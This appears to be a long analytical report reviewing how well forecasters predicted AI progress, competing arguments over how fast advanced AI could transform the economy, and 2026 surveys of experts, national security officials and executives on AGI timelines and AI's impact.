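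That calculation would have been harder to make at the time. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. If a forecaster starts from that figure instead of 2%, both methods give a little over 50% for September 2026. Using the right scale therefore helps only if the forecaster also knows which recent results belong to the trend.

By Todd's account, he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

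### Forecasters who came closer

Not everyone underestimated AI. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress over 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

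| Measure | Near the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
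| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from a model that may not have been the best at them. Forecasters predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, where some assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might look dangerous.

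Respondents to AI Digest's survey gave a higher forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 than Todd later gave for the end of 2026. Todd had more information than they did, so the more likely reason for their higher forecast is that they already took rapid progress seriously enough to extend the trend.

Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple in a year, the high end of what many respondents assumed, they would have forecast $19 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. The same forecasters expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

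*AI 2027* is a harder test because it laid out a whole sequence of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that its quantitative predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for 20 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 would take about 31 months. Company revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, with OpenAI at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind, with the best score rising from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

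As more results came in, the estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90% in August. Some of the rise may reflect a change in what they counted, because in August they removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the result had been slow. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey they used. The scenario had also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a single national effort in mid-2026, but this had not happened.

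By November, AI was speeding up AI research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later, according to calculations by Lifland and colleagues. That figure depends on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it is much less certain than a benchmark score. *AI 2027* was also graded by its own authors, and their February grade depended on how they combined the results. It rose from 65% to 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories.

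Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the 2021 scenario with what happened.

### Does the record favour short timelines?

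When AI achieves a result, that is some evidence in favour of the forecasters who thought it more likely. Suppose that in 2025 one forecaster gave a 35% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and another gave 7%. If AI solves one by then, our trust in the first forecaster relative to the second should rise by a factor of five, because the first thought the result five times as likely. If we had previously considered the second four times as likely as the first to understand AI progress, we should then lean slightly towards the first.

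Better reasoning models probably caused all three surprises, so the surprises are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. We therefore should not apply another factor of five for FrontierMath and another for LiveCodeBench Pro.

The errors about mathematics also weaken the AI Impacts surveys as a reason to expect human-level AI in the middle of the century or later. But moving every date in those surveys earlier by the same amount would be too simple. In 2023, the researchers most often named a job in computing or mathematics as one of the last that AI would take over, so they were wrong about the order as well as the speed.

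How accurately people forecast benchmark scores does little to settle when human-level AI will arrive. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected it after 2030 forecast slightly more accurately than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason the groups did about equally well is that people with long timelines do not always expect slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for long timelines because he doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do.

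It is also hard to use the record of short forecasts to correct long ones. If company leaders' six-month forecasts can take 18 months to come true, their five-year forecasts might also come true a year late, after six years, or they might take three times as long, 15 years. Todd's rule of thumb is consistent with both. The nine-year difference matters a great deal to anyone planning a power grid.

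Forecasters have had few chances to demonstrate skill over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, including AI. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Superintelligence would be a large and unprecedented change, so a formula that assumes no change would be right every year until it arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to the long-range views of people who do well. This would be an improvement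 if skill at forecasting near-term milestones carries over to forecasting superintelligence, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate than forecasts about mathematics. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. They underestimated AI revenue, but $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the American economy. Their accuracy does little to show whether AI's effects will come quickly or slowly, because people with either view would have made the same forecast. Todd saw a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but still wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

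## How quickly could highly capable AI disrupt society?

AI could enable a damaging cyberattack as soon as one capable group decided to launch it. AI could transform the whole economy only if firms, hospitals and governments changed how they work. Some researchers think this would take decades even if AI kept improving quickly. Others think AI could do much of the adoption work itself, and that a century of technological progress could happen in ten years.

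### The case for slow change

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They call AI "normal" because they think that, even if it is important, it has to pass through the same stages as other normal technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and that each stage can only happen so fast.

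Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. A lack of suitable hardware can hold it back, and so can researchers' habit of concentrating on popular ideas. For decades, most researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages have their own limits.

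Someone then has to turn the method into a product that works in a particular setting. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive on more realistic roads and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because cars, unlike chess programs, can't fail harmlessly while they learn. Firms also leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI may have to learn some jobs separately in each organisation.

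Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, can be slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to discover these changes by experiment.

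Institutions have good reasons to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime. Most institutions still used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

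Narayanan and Kapoor go further than many people who expect AI to spread slowly, because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They expect there to be few tasks at which AI could far outperform people who use AI. For instance, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI does become much better at either, their case for slow change will be weaker, because that case assumes that people stay in control of how organisations use AI.

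Their more recent position relies less on such predictions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written.

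Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Many sceptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps with computer simulations. This is a sensible question, because bottlenecks can change. Governments can shorten the wait for a committee meeting, although trials still have to wait for a patient's disease to run its course.

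### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI matches human researchers, it will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless the world agrees to slow down.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, with technology advancing ten times faster but people thinking and negotiating at their usual speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

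The argument depends on how fast AI research effort is growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure this effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same thinking.

| Input | Growth per year, as of early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train the largest models | 4.5-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold |
| Effective training compute (the first two combined) | more than 10-fold |
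| Computation available for running models | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | at least 25-fold |
| Human research effort | at most 4% |

Progress in training can increase research effort by making AI researchers cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that when effective training compute rises tenfold, a company can run an equally good model for about a tenth of the cost. The cost of matching GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in under three years, which supports this assumption. If each AI researcher costs a tenth as much to run and there are 2.5 times as many chips, a company can run 25 times as many AI researchers.

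While AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, growth in its contribution hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, total research starts to grow nearly as fast as AI's contribution.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then work out how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. They use the same kind of formula as for AI software above, g = k × L^λ / S^β, but S is now the level of technology in the whole economy, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4.

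For progress to become ten times faster, L^0.75 must rise tenfold, so research effort (L) must rise about 21.5-fold. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. Together, the two increases multiply research effort by about 620.

Their forecasts for AI are far above this. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase training compute. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold over a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over a decade.

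However much thinking AI adds, some experiments still take time because, for example, cells have to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment by raising the required increase in effort from about 1,000-fold, which is their estimate rounded up, to 10,000-fold. One of their formulas gives a similar figure, roughly 7,400-fold, if thinking accounts for 70% of research input, physical resources account for the rest, and those resources do not grow at all. They also expect AI to plan better experiments, use simulations and old data, and direct people to run more experiments at once.

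But all of these formulas assume that more thinking keeps helping at the same rate, no matter how much there already is. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. With that formula, a ten-million-fold increase makes progress only a little more than ten times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", so the enormous margin in their main calculation is much less reassuring than it looks.

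MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that their century of progress could also be very uneven, coming mostly from fields such as mathematics and computer science, with hardly any in medicine. In that case, they could be right about how fast people make discoveries, and Narayanan and Kapoor about how slowly those discoveries change ordinary life.

### Could AI do the work of adoption?

People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, and few knew how. AI that could do any remote job could itself study how a firm works, plan a reorganisation, replace the old software, train the staff and draft any applications to regulators. It could do this for thousands of firms at once and apply what it learned at one to the others. New firms could avoid reorganising by using AI for most jobs from the start.

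MacAskill and Moorhouse apply a similar idea to industry. AI would design robots and manage the human workers who built the first ones. A humanoid robot cost about $100,000 when they wrote. If it could work almost around the clock, it might work five times as many hours as a person paid $50,000 a year, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After annual running costs of about $25,000, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could use the profits to buy more robots.

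This calculation assumes a robot that can do the worker's job. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect AI to fix this, since controlling a robot is largely a software problem. But they also expect industrial growth to start gradually, because people will have to build the first good robots.

Permits could delay new factories as well. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, but in many places approval alone can take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if even one country waived its permit requirements and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and other countries would be under great pressure to do the same.

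AI still could not do many things for an organisation. A hospital has to accept legal responsibility for its treatments, and a bank may refuse to show its records to an AI company. Officials keep to their procedures even in an emergency. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. But the vaccine reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, far sooner than usual.

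AI would reduce delays caused by a shortage of expertise more than those caused by law, distrust or slow physical processes. Historical examples such as electrification involve a mix of these delays, so they are an uncertain guide to how quickly a more capable technology would spread.

### Why the slowest task matters

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts AI executives who expect AI to have a large effect on growth within years with economists whose papers suggest that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Coey attributes the difference largely to bottlenecks, which economists call weak links.

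The term comes from work by the economist Michael Kremer, who was partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle was an extraordinary machine, but it exploded because a rubber seal became brittle in the cold. In many kinds of production, too, doing one task brilliantly cannot make up for failing at another. Economists call such tasks complements.

American history partly supports this view. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

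Suppose a law firm spends ten hours on each case, nine on research and drafting and one in court, and AI cuts the first nine hours to almost nothing. If the lawyers now spend all their time in court, they can finish at most ten cases in the time that one used to take. The same tenfold limit applies to AI research when people still do a tenth of the work. Even this assumes that every lawyer can argue in court and that the courts can hear ten times as many cases. If the people who did the research cannot do anything else, the firm will finish no more cases than before.

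Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more general formula for what happens when AI does some tasks without limit:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here, s is those tasks' share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can substitute one task for another. When σ is zero, producers need tasks in fixed proportions, as with the legal cases. When it is 1 or above, there are no weak links, and an unlimited supply of one task would be enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

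| What becomes free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour, roughly the cognitive half | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine-tenths of all work | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The formula assumes that the number of people doing the remaining tasks stays the same. If all the workers in the last row moved to the remaining tenth of the work and did it equally well, ten times as many people would be doing it, and output would be ten times higher than the formula gives. At a σ of 0.3, the gain would be about 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. So the limit depends a great deal on whether people can change jobs, as well as on σ, which is hard to measure.

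Economic growth is a poor measure of how disruptive AI is. The figure of 1.19 in the second row represents a 19% gain in output, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites as part of the case for expecting only modest growth. But in this example AI has taken over work that accounts for half of all pay. Tens of millions of Americans would have to find other work, while total output rose by less than it normally does in a decade.

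### If AI does the last tenth too

If AI also learns to argue in court, the tenfold limit on the law firm disappears. Output across the economy would then depend on the supply of machines, energy and raw materials, and machines could build more machines.

If production requires tasks in fixed proportions and workers can switch between them, automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold gain in output, 99% allows a hundredfold gain and 99.9% a thousandfold gain. Most of the growth comes as automation nears completion, so an economy might look fairly ordinary when AI could already do most of its work. Modest effects at that stage would be weak evidence that later effects would be modest too.

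Jones and Tonetti simulate economic growth when AI automates research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 in their main case. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This means that nothing in the model is left to slow growth, not that actual income could become infinite. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to a low rate, because it then depends on how fast people get better at those tasks.

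These dates rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly each industry had automated its tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If ChatGPT's estimates were double the true rates, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

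The simulations also base their pace of automation on history, and even the faster one uses the computer industry's record from before today's AI agents. If AI surpassed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, which the AI Futures Project considers quite possible, automation would be much faster than in either simulation. Jones and Tonetti show that weak links can delay an explosion in growth for decades, but how long depends on how fast AI learns the remaining tasks.

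Other economists get a different result from a similar starting point. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bottlenecks matter less if AI keeps removing them before they hold up growth for long.

### Economic effects so far

As most forecasters had expected, AI had not had a large effect on total output or employment by autumn 2026. Its effects on particular occupations have varied. Narayanan and Kapoor noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators in 2025. Jones points out that radiologists, however, have become more numerous and better paid since Hinton's forecast in 2016. Jones explains the difference by weak links. When AI does three-quarters of a job, the remaining quarter can become more valuable and wages can rise, but when it does the whole job,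 wages fall.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by less than 1% on the first estimate and about 7% on the second. Even the higher figure is far from an industrial revolution, though it would be a large gain from one technology.

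How fast AI adoption looks depends on whether people count users or hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. That was before coding agents became common.

The leading AI companies' annualised revenue more than tripled in the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that AI may take less than 40 years to catch on. But that revenue was still tiny compared with the American economy, and a firm can pay for AI long before it reorganises itself to use AI well. The revenue figures are therefore compatible with both slow and fast change.

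### Shocks that need no diffusion

AI can make a whole economy more productive only if millions of organisations use it well, but one group using it may be enough to do serious harm. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking a single link can stop the whole chain. An attacker might use AI that was superhuman at software engineering to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

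Slow adoption of new technology could make the disruption worse. When AI finds a flaw in widely used software, one attacker can exploit it immediately, but every hospital and water company that uses it has to install the fix. The organisations slowest to adopt new technology are often also the slowest to update old systems.

The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). These totals include every kind of online fraud, and the totals can rise because more victims report their losses, so the increase does not show how much AI contributed.

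The institute asked LEAP's panellists what cybercrime losses the FBI would report in future. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even the higher figure implies growth of about 22% a year, less than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts are therefore not forecasting an explosion in cybercrime, though they may have good reasons to expect losses to grow more slowly.

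They are more worried about rare disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. For experts, this implies an overall chance of very roughly 30% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error introduced by AI into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

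Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified abilities and has its own dynamics, so their estimate of decades does not apply to it. An army need not wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt AI, and fear of a rival may lead it to accept risks that a hospital would not. Armies can also be slow buyers, and a fleet of drones takes time to manufacture, but software for breaking into an enemy's networks does not have that manufacturing delay.

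Governments can also cause sudden disruption when they respond to AI. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that Anthropic had already released. The more firms abroad rely on American models, the more a decision like this could harm them.

### How large an impact do experts expect by 2040?

In April and May 2026, LEAP's panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity. Levels 9 and 10 include agriculture and the rise of humans. The table gives the average probabilities reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

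| Impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

Among panellists who had also answered in summer 2025, the share of experts who considered Level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from Level 7 to Level 8. Most panellists (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The public's average forecast was 7.25, lower than the experts' 8.06 and the superforecasters' 7.89.

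Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so the experts' most common forecast fits their view of how important AI will be. It fits their view of the timing less well, because electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity much, while the experts think AI will probably have at least as large an impact on society within 14 years.

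## What do policymakers and executives expect from AI?

In mid-2026, a group of American national security officials and advisers gave 2032 as their best guess for human-level AI, about two decades earlier than the date by which LEAP's experts gave it an even chance. A few months before, executives at nearly 6,000 firms had predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. The executives may not have been any more sceptical than the officials, since nobody asked them about human-level AI or anything after early 2029.

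### National security officials

Good surveys of policymakers are scarce. The fullest recent one comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Its report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 people surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The survey defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all of them.

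In a survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median respondent was 90% confident that AGI would arrive by 2040.

The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence. The share who expected that step to take no more than ten years was 81%. If that figure includes the twenty sceptics in its total, almost everyone expected the step to happen within a decade or not at all.

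These dates are much earlier than LEAP's, partly because LEAP set a stricter test for AGI and required a majority of its panel to agree that a system had passed it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe their results as close to professional forecasts, but one of their two comparisons is with a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is a less demanding standard.

The respondents were also not typical officials. The institute recruited them through professional networks, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Fewer than a third of the 350 people it invited completed the survey, and officials who rarely think about AI had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to recursive self-improvement, supported the project.

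Many respondents were both bullish and worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The institute also highlights that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable, counting only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those 56, 45% (about 25 people) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16% put the two in the same range.

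### Legislators

There seems to be no comparable survey of national legislators. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before today's AI agents existed.

The nearest substitute for a survey of Congress is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post used Claude to search for every member's public statements on AI, then another model to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 of the 535 members scored highly, with no clear difference between the parties. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members.

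The author warns that the scores are noisy, and the label seems to cover different beliefs. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects a new species more intelligent than humans to appear "in our lifetime". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is also on the list, but his quotation in the post only calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, and someone who compares AI to electricity could agree with that. Other members may think a good deal about superintelligence but never mention it in public, because voters are asking about prices and hospitals.

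### Executives

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on business leaders. The researchers worked with central banks to survey senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives reported how AI had affected the number of employees and the volume of sales per employee at their own firms over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three.

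About nine in ten reported no effect so far on either measure. They expected more in future, as did American employees who answered the same questions:

| Who answered | Expected effect on productivity over three years | Expected effect on number of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| American executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| British executives | +1.9% | −1.4% |
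| American employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

The averages don't show how much executives' expectations differed. Across the four countries, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity and 12% expected a gain of more than 5%.

That was the highest answer available, and Yotzov and colleagues counted it as 7.5%. An executive who expected AI to double productivity therefore counted the same as one who expected a gain of 6%. If a quarter of the executives who chose the top answer expected a doubling, the true average would be about 4.2% instead of 1.4%.

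Respondents to the survey also gave a single expectation rather than a range. An executive might see an 80% chance that AI will do nothing for the firm and a 20% chance that it will double productivity. That executive would probably tick "no impact" because it is the most likely outcome, even though the average gain across both outcomes is 20%. So the survey is a good guide to what executives are budgeting for, but it does not measure how much weight they give to superintelligence.

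### How executives compare with experts

Over the same few years, economists and AI specialists also expected modest effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners compared the expectations of five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2% in the medium term.

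The two groups' expectations are close. An extra half a percentage point a year adds up to about 1.5% over three years, and American executives' answers imply that AI will raise output at their firms by about 1.1%, since they expect sales per employee to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. The comparison is rough, because the executives' answers don't cover firms that don't exist yet and AI may not account for all of the extra half point.

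Even when the economists assumed very rapid progress, their forecasts changed less than one might expect. Wladawsky-Berger reports that when they supposed AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they forecast growth of 3.3% in that year and unemployment of 6%, up from 4%. Executives who expect little from AI by 2029 may be mistaken, but many economists share their view.

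Other surveys of executives appear to contradict one another about jobs. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), based on 603 responses from finance chiefs in late 2025, found little sign that firms expected AI to reduce employment soon. TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports that, in a survey by the consultancy Teneo, 67% of large companies expected to create more entry-level jobs. But The Next Web reports that nearly all of the 825 senior leaders surveyed by the consultancy Mercer expected AI to cause at least some job cuts within two years.

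Wording explains much of this. A bank that replaces 50 clerks with AI and hires 80 engineers has cut some jobs because of AI but employs more people overall. The Mercer result is therefore not a forecast of falling employment.

Executives have also been too optimistic. In 2024, 49% of chief executives surveyed by IBM expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. When IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in early 2026, only 10% said that advanced AI was the main driver of growth, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026).

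### What leaders have said in public

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to agree could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

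World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations the following week. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), by the head of the Future of Life Institute, reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and France's Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb wanted stronger controls. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models.

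President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Speaking to the Assembly a few hours later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards.

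On 30 November, Burnham went further, telling a House of Commons committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wants countries to accept the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham plans to use the position to promote a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

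Burnham and Trump disagree about what to do, but their statements do not show that they expect different things from AI. Trump may think superintelligence is hype, or he may think it is so important that America has to build it first. Several members of Congress hold the second view. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, among those who take AGI seriously but worry only about losing the race to China. Ricketts has suggested that AGI may be the finish line of that race.

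### Four positions that look alike

A leader who makes no preparations for superintelligence may never have thought about it, may think it improbable, may expect it to change society slowly, or may accept the idea and still do nothing. The reason matters because a good briefing could greatly influence a minister who has never considered the idea, but not one who already accepts it.

Leaders who have never considered superintelligence are hard to identify, since they have said nothing about it. They probably include some of the 151 silent members of Congress. National security respondents described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before. Chief executives of large companies are less likely to be completely unfamiliar with the idea. Fortune (2023) reported that 42% of those polled at a Yale summit thought AI could destroy humanity within five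 to ten years. According to Futurism, 42% of those polled said that people were exaggerating the risk, so many had at least formed an opinion.

Twenty respondents told the Institute for Security and Technology that AI would never move from AGI to superintelligence. A few respondents objected to the terms themselves. One thought they were not useful for making policy, and others suspected companies of stretching the definitions to attract investment. These people have considered the prospect and rejected it, rather than ignoring it.

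The clearest examples of people who expect powerful AI to take effect slowly are the economists who forecast 3.3% growth even with AI that surpasses humans at most tasks. Few executives have stated the same view in full. KPMG's American chief, Tim Walsh, comes close in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), where he argues that most companies cannot yet see a return on their AI spending because they need time to change how they have worked for many years. But Walsh was talking about today's AI, and might expect superintelligence to have quite different effects.

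The national security survey shows belief without action most clearly. In its foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that officials have largely judged AI correctly, but that this has not been enough to get their institutions to act. They call this "gap between judgment and action" the finding that underlies all the others.

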